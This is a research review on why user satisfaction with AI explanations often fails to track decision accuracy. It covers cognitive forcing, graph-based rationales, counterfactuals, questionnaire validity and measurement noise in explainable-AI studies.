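The appeal of an empty explanation also depends on people having little reason to examine it. The photocopier experiment is weak evidence that inconvenience is enough to make them look, and Eiband and colleagues deliberately chose a low-risk app, leaving decisions such as medical ones for later work. Cruz and Lombrozo provide better evidence. They asked some people a follow-up question that only a complete explanation would have prepared them to answer, and had others write their own explanation, much as Rozenblit and Keil did with zippers. Both tasks made circular explanations with jargon less satisfying.

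Writing an explanation roughly halved the advantage of jargon, from about 1.1 points to 0.5. People who had read jargon also became less confident that others would think well of their explanation, while those who had not became slightly more confident. Among those who wrote good explanations after reading jargon, only 22% used any technical terms. The rest lost more confidence than those who did.

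## Why do people rate some helpful aids lower?

People can be satisfied by an empty explanation that doesn't help them, and they can rate a helpful aid lower than an unhelpful one. The usual account is that people dislike effort and the most useful aids require it. This fits much of the evidence, including older research on computer interfaces and teaching. It does not fit a 2026 experiment in which one kind of aid raised people's workload in two tasks but got lower ratings in only one.

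### Computer interfaces and physics classes

In 1994, Jakob Nielsen and Jonathan Levy compared users' preferences with their performance in 57 published studies of interfaces. The two agreed in about three quarters of the cases, according to Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) describes two cases where they did not. Users consistently preferred an interface that slowed them down in one case, and in the other they preferred the slower of two input methods as long as it was no more than 20% slower. The second preference may have been sensible if users gave up a little speed for something they valued more.

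Kissel (1995), in *The Effect of Computer Experience on Subjective and Objective Software Usability Measures*, was less optimistic than Nielsen and Levy. He found only a weak link between people's opinions and their performance, and the link varied with their experience of computers. Raghavan and Perlman (2000), in *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ*, reported that the gap between ratings and performance can also depend on whether people give their ratings during the work or afterwards.

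Hornbæk and Law later collected raw data from 73 studies and found correlations of .16 between satisfaction and accuracy and .20 between satisfaction and speed, so satisfaction accounted for only 3% to 4% of the variation in performance. This is compatible with Nielsen and Levy's finding that users preferred the better-performing design in three quarters of comparisons, because an average over many users can favour the better design even when individual ratings predict performance poorly. But Hornbæk and Law had asked for data from 386 studies, and the 73 they could use may not be typical.

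The best-known result on teaching comes from *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019). The study compared two ways of teaching the same material to 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the lecture, the instructor solved problems while students listened and filled in a handout. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups with the instructor's help, then saw the same solution. The students swapped methods for a second topic. After each class, they rated how much they had learned and then took a 12-question test.

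Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about two thirds of the way up. But they rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. After the lecture, they also agreed more strongly that they would like all their physics courses taught that way.

Interviews with 17 of the students suggest why. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed, 14 mentioned frustration and confusion, and ten worried that nobody would correct the mistakes they made in class. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Deslauriers and colleagues think the students judged how much they were learning by how smoothly the class went, and so took their struggle in the active classes as a sign that they weren't learning. They cite an earlier experiment in which people who watched a five-minute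 video of a halting lecturer expected to remember less than people who watched a fluent one, but remembered the same amount.

To test this, the researchers measured smoothness by how strongly students agreed that "The instructor was effective at teaching". Students who agreed more felt they had learned more, and once the analysis accounted for this agreement, the type of class made no difference to how much they felt they had learned. The test is weak, since students who feel they learned a lot will probably call the teaching effective. A 20-minute talk at the start of another course gave more interesting results. In it, an instructor explained that a feeling of learning can mislead and that struggle can be a good sign. By the end of the course, 75% of students said the talk had made them more favourable towards active learning. There was no comparison group, but the answers suggest that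 students' dislike depended partly on what they thought the effort meant.

Later studies of teaching don't all agree. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt that they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But in a randomised trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt that they learned more in the active sessions. This may be because medical students judge their own learning better, which would fit a result from Harvard, where students who already knew more physics had a sense of their learning that better matched their test scores.

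### Making people think before they accept an answer

Cognitive forcing features in an interface make people think before they accept an AI's answer. They affect users roughly as the active class affected physics students. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to catch hasty diagnoses. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 online participants.

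Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested a swap and showed how much each of four replacements would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and picked the wrong ingredient. Two of the designs showed all this at once, and one of them added the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs worked as follows:

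- On demand: people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- Update: people first made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Wait: people saw the suggestion after 30 seconds.

A sixth design had no AI. Each person used two designs and rated them from 1 to 5.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
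| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 points, though people still did much worse on the meals where the AI was wrong than people with no AI. It did not improve overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people with forcing found the right ingredient on about 67% of meals, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once, and this offset the gain.

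The paper's abstract states that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and later authors often repeat this. The averages give it only limited support. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but the differences in trust and in wanting to use the system could be due to chance, and the three forcing designs did not differ reliably from one another. The main evidence is that people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, but this correlation could reflect differences between people. Someone who trusts any AI will rate it highly and follow its mistakes, whichever design they use.

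The results also fit badly with the idea that people rate forcing lower because they dislike effort, since participants found the task equally difficult with and without it. Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys demanding thought. People high in need for cognition trusted the forcing designs less (3.56 against 3.89) and were less keen to use them (3.44 against 3.75), while the ratings of the others did not reliably change. If effort were the problem, the people who enjoy it least should have disliked forcing most.

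### Counterfactuals and rules

In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than highlighted factors but seemed to decide better with them. Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, found a similar pattern in business process prediction, where an AI uses records of past cases to forecast how a current one will end. Their 179 participants judged four loan applications from a Dutch bank, two of which the AI had predicted wrongly. They made each decision before and after seeing an explanation, and each person saw only one type, either highlighted factors, a rule or a counterfactual. The researchers told some participants that the AI was 96% accurate and others 63%, although everyone saw the same predictions.

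Participants who saw counterfactuals made 0.31 more correct decisions out of four after the explanation than before it (p = .002), while the other two kinds of explanation did not reliably improve accuracy. But participants rated rules highest for both satisfaction and simplicity, and counterfactuals lowest, with a gap of about 0.4 points out of 5.

About three quarters of the gain came from people who thought the AI was 63% accurate. Their average rose from 2.39 correct decisions to 2.84, but the published figures for this group are inconsistent. They reportedly agreed with the AI on 3.48 of the four cases after the explanation. The AI was right on only two, so they must have accepted at least 1.48 of its wrong predictions and made at most 2.52 correct decisions. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence that counterfactuals helped. The low ratings for counterfactuals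 are more credible, because Cau and Spano's participants also found them hard.

### Reasons drawn as a graph

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative experiment here because the same aid did well in one task and badly in another. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the reasons for an answer, and people saw the same reasoning either as text with headings and bullet points or as a graph. Each box in the graph held a premise or conclusion shortened to a few words, such as "5am-6am", "walking toward" and "Statue of Liberty". Coloured lines showed which boxes supported or contradicted others. People could open and close branches, and hover over a box to read the full sentence.

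Each of the 204 online participants worked on either verbal or visual problems. A verbal problem might list someone's movements and ask when that person could have gone to the park. The visual problems were grids of shapes with a missing panel, like the puzzles Cohen and colleagues used. Each person saw only text or only graphs. They answered each of 15 questions alone, read the AI's reasons, and could then change their answer. On five of the questions, the AI gave reasons for a wrong answer.

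Wang and colleagues measured trust calibration, meaning how well people accept an AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. In the table, a positive number means the result was higher with graphs than with text. Numbers marked "about" were derived from the published statistics and were not reliably different from zero.

| Difference with graphs | Verbal problems | Visual problems |
|---|---|---|
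| Accepted the AI's wrong answers | −14.4 points | about +11 points |
| Rejected the AI's right answers | about +3 points | +18.6 points |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | +12.7 points | −23.3 points |
| Accepted or rejected the AI's answer correctly, all questions | about +3 points | −16.5 points |
| Rated satisfaction | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Rated workload | +0.53 | +0.94 |

On the verbal problems, graphs helped people notice when the AI was wrong only on the hard questions, where people accepted wrong answers 19.9 points less often. People still rated the graphs lower than the text for satisfaction, usability and how much they had learned. On the visual problems, people were worse at judging the AI's answers with graphs, on both easy and hard questions, but rated the graphs higher for satisfaction, engagement and helpfulness.

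The overall gain on the verbal problems was small because the AI was wrong on only a third of the questions. No participant saw both formats, so the higher ratings for one format don't show that people would have chosen it over the other.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in performance to how well the graph fitted the problem. Verbal problems consist of statements that lead to other statements, so a reader can follow the lines and find the step that fails. To check a claim about a grid of shapes, a reader has to look back at the picture, which the graph did not show. The researchers don't conclude that all diagrams are bad for visual problems, and many participants asked for marks on the picture itself. This explains why the graphs helped in one task and hurt in the other, but not why the ratings went the opposite way.

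### Is checking worth the trouble?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) give the most developed version of the effort account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, it changes nothing and many people will just accept the answer. An explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

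In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. One kind of explanation highlighted the AI's route, which ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In small and medium mazes, people accepted the wrong exit about as often with the highlighted route as without it. In large mazes, which took much longer to solve alone, they accepted it less often with the route. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help even in large mazes, because following them took so much work. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

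People also accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when each correct maze earned 50 cents rather than one cent. If the AI is right 80% of the time and checking always leads to the right answer, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 20 percentage points. That is worth 10 cents a maze at the higher rate but only a fifth of a cent at the lower, which few people would trace a long route to earn.

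In the last study, 76 people chose between doing a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment until people were roughly indifferent between the two options. People gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for the highlighted route than for written directions. They therefore valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work. In medium mazes, they also relied less on wrong answers with the highlighted route than with the written directions. People valued the better aid more here because the feature that saved them effort also exposed the AI's mistakes.

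Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret cognitive forcing the same way. A delay or an extra click means that accepting the AI's answer without thinking takes more time or effort, so fewer people do it. On this view, a forcing design and a highlighted route both reduce overreliance, but users would like only the route, since it makes their work easier.

### More work, higher ratings

The graph experiment contradicts this simple link between effort and liking. Graphs raised reported workload in both tasks, and raised it more on the visual problems, where people liked them better. Something other than workload must have determined whether people rated the graphs higher or lower.

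The cost-benefit account could explain this if people working on the visual problems thought the graphs were worth the extra work, and they did rate the graphs as more helpful. But the graphs made their judgments worse, so the account would still have to explain why people thought the graphs helped.

Perhaps the graphs were easier to take in. People often judge how well they understand something by how easily they can process it, as the physics students seem to have done. On the visual problems, people spent 28.2 seconds on each question with graphs and 36.7 seconds with text, and one said that the graph "breaks down complex visual patterns into simple ones". On the verbal problems, they took about as long with either format, and 17.5% of those with graphs complained about the branching, compared with 7.8% on the visual problems. This explanation fits the ratings but not the workload scores,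 because people who find something easier to process should not report that it was more work. A graph might be quick to read but hard to match to the picture, though the researchers did not measure ease of reading separately.

Wang and colleagues suggest that on the visual problems, the graph made people feel they understood, and they relied on that feeling instead of checking, much like the illusion of explanatory depth. If so, people should mainly have accepted more of the AI's wrong answers. They may have done so, but the clearer effect was that they rejected more of its right ones. The explanation could still be correct if the graphs made people more confident in their own first answers.

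Engagement would explain how workload and satisfaction can rise together, since people often enjoy puzzles because they are hard. On the visual problems, people rated graphs 0.99 points more engaging than text. But people on the verbal problems could click on the same kind of graph and did not find it reliably more engaging than text. Engagement is also so close to satisfaction that the engagement ratings may only restate the difference in satisfaction without explaining it.

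People may also dislike aids that show them mistakes. Physics students in the active class kept running into their own errors, and in Chromik and colleagues' online experiment, people's ratings of their understanding fell most after they saw their test results. The graphs showed people the AI's mistakes instead. On the verbal problems, 22.8% of people with graphs said that their confidence in the design depended on whether the AI's reasoning was right, compared with 5.9% on the visual problems. One wrote that after seeing an error, "I didn't trust the AI to give me a correct answer". This is a reasonable response to an AI that is wrong a third of the time. People may have given the graphs a low rating that the AI deserved, because the graphs made its errors visible.

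Results on cognitive forcing give this idea mixed support. As the idea predicts, people high in need for cognition caught more of the AI's errors with forcing and trusted the AI less. But the others also caught more errors, up from 9% to 26% of the meals where the AI was wrong, and their trust did not change.

The figures from the graph experiment imply that people with graphs rejected about one more of the AI's 15 answers than people with text, on both verbal and visual problems. If disagreeing with the AI were unpleasant in itself, ratings should have fallen in both tasks. Ratings may instead depend on whether people can see where the AI's reasoning goes wrong. On a verbal problem, the graph let them find a false step, which could make the whole system look unreliable. On a visual problem, they may have kept their own answer without finding anything wrong with the AI's. Wang and colleagues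 did not ask people to point out the errors they noticed, so their data cannot show whether this explanation is right.

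## What do questionnaires about explanations measure?

In the graph experiment, people may have given the graphs low ratings because the AI made mistakes. A rating out of 5 can't show whether they were judging the graphs or the AI. Researchers usually deal with this by asking several questions, then testing whether the answers measure what they are supposed to. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has standard tests for this, but researchers have applied only some of them to questionnaires about AI explanations.

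### Reliability and validity

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results. Someone who fills it in twice, with nothing changed in between, should get about the same score, and their answers to similar questions should agree. A questionnaire is valid if its scores reflect what researchers want to measure. Loan officers might answer consistently when asked how much they like a chart's colours, but their answers would be a poor measure of how well they understand the chart.

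Researchers look for several kinds of evidence that a questionnaire is valid. Its statements should cover the whole concept, so experts often review a draft before anyone answers it. If the questionnaire is supposed to measure satisfaction and trust separately, people's answers about satisfaction should correlate more strongly with one another than with their answers about trust. Scores should also predict the outcomes the concept implies. If satisfying explanations lead to good decisions, as Hoffman and colleagues proposed, people with higher satisfaction scores should make better decisions.

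Papers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to different statements rise and fall together. It compares how much the answers to each statement vary between people with how much people's total scores vary. For a questionnaire with k statements:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the statements / variance of the total score)

Take two statements whose answers each have a variance of 1. If the answers are unrelated, the total score has a variance of 2, and alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/2) = 0. If everyone gives the same answer to both, the variance of the total is 4, and alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/4) = 1. When all the statements vary equally, alpha depends only on how many there are and on the average correlation r between them:

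alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Eight statements with an average correlation of 0.43 between them have an alpha of 0.86, and sixteen with the same average correlation have an alpha of 0.92. Adding statements can therefore raise a questionnaire's alpha even when the average correlation stays the same.

Alpha is calculated only from questionnaire answers, so it doesn't measure whether satisfied people decide well. Officers asked whether an explanation is clear, easy to follow and simple to read would produce a very high alpha, because they would be answering almost the same question three times. A low alpha is a warning because inconsistent answers can't predict much, but a high alpha only rules out that problem.

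### The eight statements

Hoffman and colleagues called their questionnaire the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. People rate each of its eight statements from 1 to 5.

| The explanation... | What a person's answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Lets them understand how the tool works | Their sense of their own knowledge |
| Is satisfying | A feeling |
| Has sufficient detail | How much they wanted to know |
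| Seems complete | Whether they notice a gap |
| Tells them how to use the tool | Whether they could now use it, which they could try |
| Is useful to their goals | What they expect, unless they have seen results |
| Shows them how accurate the tool is | A belief that researchers could compare with its real accuracy |
| Lets them judge when to trust it and when not to | A belief that researchers could compare with the advice they accept |

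Only the second statement mentions satisfaction. To rate the first, people must judge their own understanding, which they get wrong for objects such as zippers. To rate the fourth, they must notice what is missing from the explanation, and Cruz and Lombrozo's readers did this less often when a circular explanation contained jargon. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026), in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, object to the fourth statement because users don't always want a complete explanation.

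Researchers can check whether the last two statements are true, but people may agree with them either way. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, gave the scale to 20 people who had looked at charts of which facts a model relied on and how these affected its predictions. The median answer to the statement about accuracy was 5 out of 5, although none of the charts is designed to show how often the model is right. The participants may have been remembering the model's results, which they had explored earlier in the session, or they may have liked the charts and agreed with every statement.

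Ratings of an explanation can also depend on the AI's answer. *Explaining AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data* included the size of the AI's error in its analysis because the researchers expected people to react differently to an explanation if they thought the prediction was wrong.

Even agreement with the statement about understanding may be a poor measure of whether people understand the system. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* describes an experiment in which 80 people worked with an AI that diagnosed patients. Those who saw explanations of individual diagnoses gave higher ratings for satisfaction, completeness and usefulness than those who saw none. People who were only told at the start how the AI worked in general gave about the same ratings as people who received no explanation. The researchers concluded that the ratings reflect the case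 in front of the person, not an understanding of the whole system. Another possibility is that the general account was unhelpful.

### Has anyone shown that the scale is valid?

Hoffman and colleagues drafted nine statements from the psychological literature for measuring satisfaction with explanations. At a meeting of explainable AI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, 35 people judged whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary. The team kept the statements that more than half of the group considered essential or useful. They dropped the only unfavourable statement, that the explanation contains irrelevant details, because many people found it confusing. All eight remaining statements are favourable, so someone who tends to agree with whatever a questionnaire says will look satisfied.

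The team measured agreement on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means half of the judges approved of a statement. The average was 0.60 among computer scientists but 0.43 among people with doctorates, below the minimum of 0.50 that the paper cites. An average of 0.43 implies about 72% of judgments were favourable. The usual version of the method, which Lawshe introduced in 1975, counts only "essential" votes, so it could not have given a higher figure and would probably have given a lower one.

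The paper also reports an alpha of 0.86 and calls it excellent. This figure appears among the results from the 35 judges, who did not rate any explanations at that point, so it seems to show how consistently they judged the statements, not how consistently users answer them. It also doesn't fit the average correlation of 0.71 reported alongside it, since eight statements with that correlation would normally have an alpha of about 0.95.

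Hoffman and colleagues then tested whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers at their own institute rated explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions. Experts had written the good explanations, and the researchers wrote bad ones that were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a difference of one and a half standard deviations.

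Some of these figures can't be right as printed. Eight statements rated out of 5 add up to at most 40, so the volunteers may have answered all nine draft statements. The paper reports F = .455 with p < .08, but that F would give a p-value of about .5. A misplaced decimal point would explain this, because F = 4.55 gives a p-value of about .077. If so, the result is suggestive but misses the usual threshold of .05. The test was also easy. It compared a thorough explanation with a thin, partly false one, and those are much easier to tell apart than a useful explanation and an empty one, which the satisfaction ratings in Shymanski and colleagues' experiments failed to distinguish.

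Hoffman and colleagues conclude from these checks that the scale is valid, meaning that experts thought the statements belonged in it and people gave better explanations higher scores. Baer and colleagues write that the scale is widely used but "has not been psychometrically validated". They don't specify what is missing, but the 2018 paper doesn't include a large group of users rating an AI's explanations, an analysis of whether the statements measure one thing or several, or a test of whether scores predict performance. The two positions are compatible if Hoffman and colleagues are describing early checks and Baer and colleagues are asking for a full validation. For someone who wants to use the scale to predict decisions, the most important missing test is whether scores predict performance.

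Later studies have measured alpha among users, finding 0.74 for Abarca and colleagues' 20 participants and 0.91 in the study of well-being. But researchers often use other questions. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, a review of 73 papers, found that only 19 used an established set of measures, and four of those used this scale. The other 54 used questions that researchers had written themselves or adapted from someone else's, which makes it hard to compare ratings across studies.

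### One impression or several?

Researchers often ask about satisfaction, trust and understanding as if these were separate qualities. Factor analysis can test whether they are, by estimating how many underlying qualities are needed to account for the pattern of people's answers.

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people compared two ways of explaining why an AI had identified a review as fake, highlighted words and written language. They compared them on six qualities, including satisfaction, trust, understandability and decision support. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at about .99, so the answers hardly distinguished them. The paper links this to the halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every answer, but still treats the six qualities as distinct, partly because earlier work does. The question format may have added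 to the overlap, because each scale ran from "much better" for one design to "much better" for the other, and someone with a clear favourite could choose the same end every time.

Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, found a less extreme pattern. They analysed 196 people's ratings of 30 counterfactual explanations, after excluding ten other participants for careless or confused answers. Ratings of feasibility, consistency, trust and fairness mostly reflected one common factor, while understandability was largely separate. But they measured understandability only by asking whether the wording was clear, so this result doesn't contradict the .99. Satisfaction depended most on whether people thought the suggested change was achievable and would lead to the result they wanted. Those are sensible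 reasons to like an explanation, but the study didn't measure whether people understood the AI or made better decisions with it.

Because of this overlap, when people in other experiments rate an aid higher for understanding, clarity and trust, as Cohen and colleagues' law students did with the AI's rationale, the three ratings may reflect a single favourable impression. If so, they are weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

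### Newer questionnaires

Researchers have since developed scales with more careful checks, though almost always against other answers instead of decisions.

Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, developed a questionnaire for systems that give several explanations during a conversation. They collected 33 statements from existing scales, including all eight from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, and wrote seven about interaction. Removing duplicates left 32, which experts rated for relevance and clarity after trying three sample systems. The scale covers learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement. Utility means how much the experience contributes to completing a task, and the scale measures it by asking people rather than by checking how they did on the task. The team set out to test whether the scale's answers were consistent,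 whether people gave similar answers when asked again, and whether it could separate better experiences from worse ones. Their listed aims did not include comparing the answers with people's decisions.

Hein and colleagues' two TechTra scales measure how transparent a technology seems to users and how much transparency they want. The team tested the scales in three studies with 191, 23 and 73 people. They say the scales can't show whether a technology is actually transparent, meaning that it gives users an accurate picture of how it works. To find that out, they say, researchers need to test users' knowledge.

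Schuff and colleagues compared their scale with what people could do. The scale measures perceived system predictability, or how well people feel they can predict what a system will do. The researchers cut 60 candidate statements to six after consulting experts, interviewing users and collecting answers from 200 people, who had seen a made-up program sort coloured shapes into two classes. Some versions of the program gave few examples or behaved inconsistently. By ordinary standards the resulting questionnaire is excellent. Scores differed between the versions, as they should. The six statements correlated with each other at .804 on average, which gives an alpha of .961, and factor analysis supported treating them as one scale.

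Another 200 people then used a real program that judged whether a sentence was positive or negative. They saw 20 of its answers, predicted its answers to new sentences, and filled in the questionnaire. Their scores had a correlation of only .05 with how many answers they predicted correctly. When the researchers made the program partly random, people's predictions got worse, but their sense that they could predict it did not change. Heatmaps made people feel more able to predict the program than bar charts did, without making them any better at it. (The groups that saw a random version had 25 people each, so the experiment could have missed a small drop in ratings.)

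A more flexible statistical model did find that people who felt more able to predict the program were moderately more accurate, while people who trusted it more were less accurate. This link is harder to interpret than the simple correlation of .05, because the model also accounted for trust, need for cognition and several other variables and allowed for curved relationships. The researchers think that people in the second experiment relied on their own sense of whether a sentence was positive and mistook this for knowledge of the program, much like the illusion of explanatory depth. With abstract shapes, people had no such sense to rely on.

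### Trust scales

Hoffman and colleagues also recommended a trust scale in their 2018 paper. They argued that it must be reliable because most of its statements resemble those in older, reliable scales. That is only an argument by analogy, since the older scales were mostly about automation such as cruise control. Factor analysis later supported the scale after one statement was removed.

One of those older scales is the Trust between People and Automation scale, from 2000. It mixes favourable statements, such as that the system is dependable, with unfavourable ones, such as that it is deceptive. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) tested it with 1,485 people, who considered either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy AI. Their answers were consistent, but scoring trust and distrust separately fitted the data clearly better. This may be because someone can be both confident in a system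 and wary of it. But people may also answer favourable and unfavourable statements differently, for example by not reading the negative ones carefully. The paper's conclusions are about the questionnaire's structure and consistency, not about whether people with higher scores follow better advice.

At least one survey is an exception. Among 286 people, scores on Silva and colleagues' 30-item survey about explanations from AI agents correlated with measures of performance as well as trust.

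| Questionnaire | Main checks | Checked against decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | 35 expert judges, eight raters | Not when it was developed |
| XAI Experience Quality | Expert ratings, pilot study | Not among the stated aims |
| TechTra | Three studies with users | No, and its developers recommend knowledge tests |
| Perceived system predictability | Interviews, factor analysis, known differences between systems | Only against predictions of the system's answers |
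| Trust between People and Automation | Factor analysis with 1,485 people | Not in the 2024 conclusions |
| Silva and colleagues' survey | Study with 286 people | Against performance with an AI agent |

### How much of the gap could be noise?

A weak correlation between ratings and accuracy could mean that the two have little to do with each other, or it could mean that researchers measured one of them badly. In the standard theory of measurement, reliability is the share of the differences in people's scores (strictly, of the variance) that is real and not due to luck. Luck in either measure makes a correlation look weaker than it is:

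observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of accuracy scores)

Suppose the true correlation between ratings and accuracy is 0.6, the ratings have a reliability of 0.9 and the accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.5. Researchers would observe a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.40.

A reliability of 0.5 might seem pessimistic, but short tests are often that unreliable. Imagine that people's true accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people. If each person makes 20 decisions, luck moves their score by about another 10 points in either direction. Real differences and luck then contribute equally, so the reliability is 0.5. It depends heavily on the number of decisions:

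| Decisions per person | Reliability of accuracy scores | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

Noise could therefore hide much of a real relationship, especially in experiments like Chae and colleagues', in which people judged four loan applications. But it is unlikely to hide a strong one in most of the research. If the reliabilities were 0.9 and 0.5, Hornbæk and Law's correlation of .16 between satisfaction and accuracy would rise to only .24, and Baer and colleagues' average correlations, which were at most .24, would rise to at most .36. Baer and colleagues found a correlation as high as .43 only among people who saw fully correct explanations, and it would rise to .64. For a true correlation of 0.6 to shrink to .16, about 92% of the variance in accuracy scores would have to come from luck.

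The calculation also doesn't adjust alpha for the halo effect. Someone who likes an AI and therefore agrees with every statement gives consistent answers, which raises alpha. The formula corrects for random error in ratings, but not for people consistently rating something other than the explanation.

Noise is an even less likely explanation when people rate one design higher but decide better with another. It spreads out individual scores without favouring either design, so it tends to cancel out in the averages. Suppose officers would really rate Design B 0.7 points above Design A on average, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1. With ten officers per design, Design A would get the higher average rating by chance in about 6% of experiments. With 100 per design, this would happen less than once in a million experiments.

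Researchers usually call an experiment well powered if it has at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference they expect. If the difference is really that large, the worse design will appear better by chance in about one such experiment in 400, and significantly better in about one in a million. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal in the physics classes, which had 149 students and differences of about half a standard deviation in both learning and ratings. It is a little more plausible for Buçinca and colleagues' main decision experiment, where about 41 of the 65 people preferred the ingredient lists. A split at least that uneven would happen about 5% of the time if people had no preference, though the successful repeat makes chance less likely.

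Adding participants does not remove errors that come from the choice of cases. Everyone in Cau and Spano's experiment judged the same eight loan applications. If a counterfactual happened to make one of the AI's mistakes obvious, it would do so for nearly everyone, and an experiment with 10,000 people would find the same advantage. To rule this out, researchers need to use many cases and analyze them as a sample, as they do with participants.

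## Do simplified test tasks predict how people will decide?

Testing people can give better evidence than a questionnaire, but testing them on real decisions is slow and expensive. Most studies therefore use an easier task, people who are easier to recruit, or a calculation that involves no people. These substitutes are useful only if their results predict how people make real decisions. Few studies have checked, and those that have suggest that the results often don't.

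### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted tests of explanations into three levels, which researchers still use.

| Level | Who takes part | Example with loans |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People who do the job, on the real task or something close to it | Loan officers decide on real applications |
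| Human-grounded | Lay people, on a simplified task | Online workers predict which applications the AI will refuse |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A program deletes the facts that the explanation highlights and measures how much the AI's answer changes |

"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that three kinds of evaluation suit different purposes. Tests with real users give the strongest evidence about a particular application. Simplified tasks suit general questions, such as which explanations people follow best under time pressure, because researchers can hold everything else constant. Computed scores suit methods that are still immature, or kinds of explanation that have already done well with people. The paper's examples of simplified tasks include forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output from its input and an explanation, and picking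 the better of two explanations, which measures preference.

A developer who reports only a computed score assumes that a higher score means people will understand the AI better, and that people who understand it better will make better decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the connections between the levels as open problems. They proposed a large table showing how well each explanation method works on each real task, which researchers could use to learn what makes tasks alike. They expected the table to be expensive because every cell would need a study in a real application. Nine years later, Baer and colleagues still described the step from accurate explanations to human understanding as largely untested.

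### From a computed score to understanding

Their experiment with coloured lines tested that step directly. Each line was a random wiggle with either a bump (Class A) or a dip (Class B) added somewhere along it. The colour showed where the added shape was but not which shape it was, so participants had to look at the line under the colour and work out the rule. Because the researchers had drawn the lines, they knew where the colour belonged and could shift it by a set amount. With a real AI, the usual scores for faithfulness are only estimates, and they can conflict.

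| Share of the colour in the right place | People | Correct predictions of the AI's answers | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People predicted worse with explanations that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. They suggest that below some threshold between 100% and 70%, further errors don't make predictions worse. They can't say where the threshold is because the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The data fit anything from a drop of 15 points to a gain of 2.

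The threshold may also just be the point where people's scores got close to chance. Accuracy fell by about 7 points between the 100% and 85% conditions and by 8 points between the 85% and 70% conditions, which looks steady. At 70%, people were already close to the 50% expected from guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further. An easier task, on which people with poor explanations still beat guessing, would help to show whether the threshold is real.

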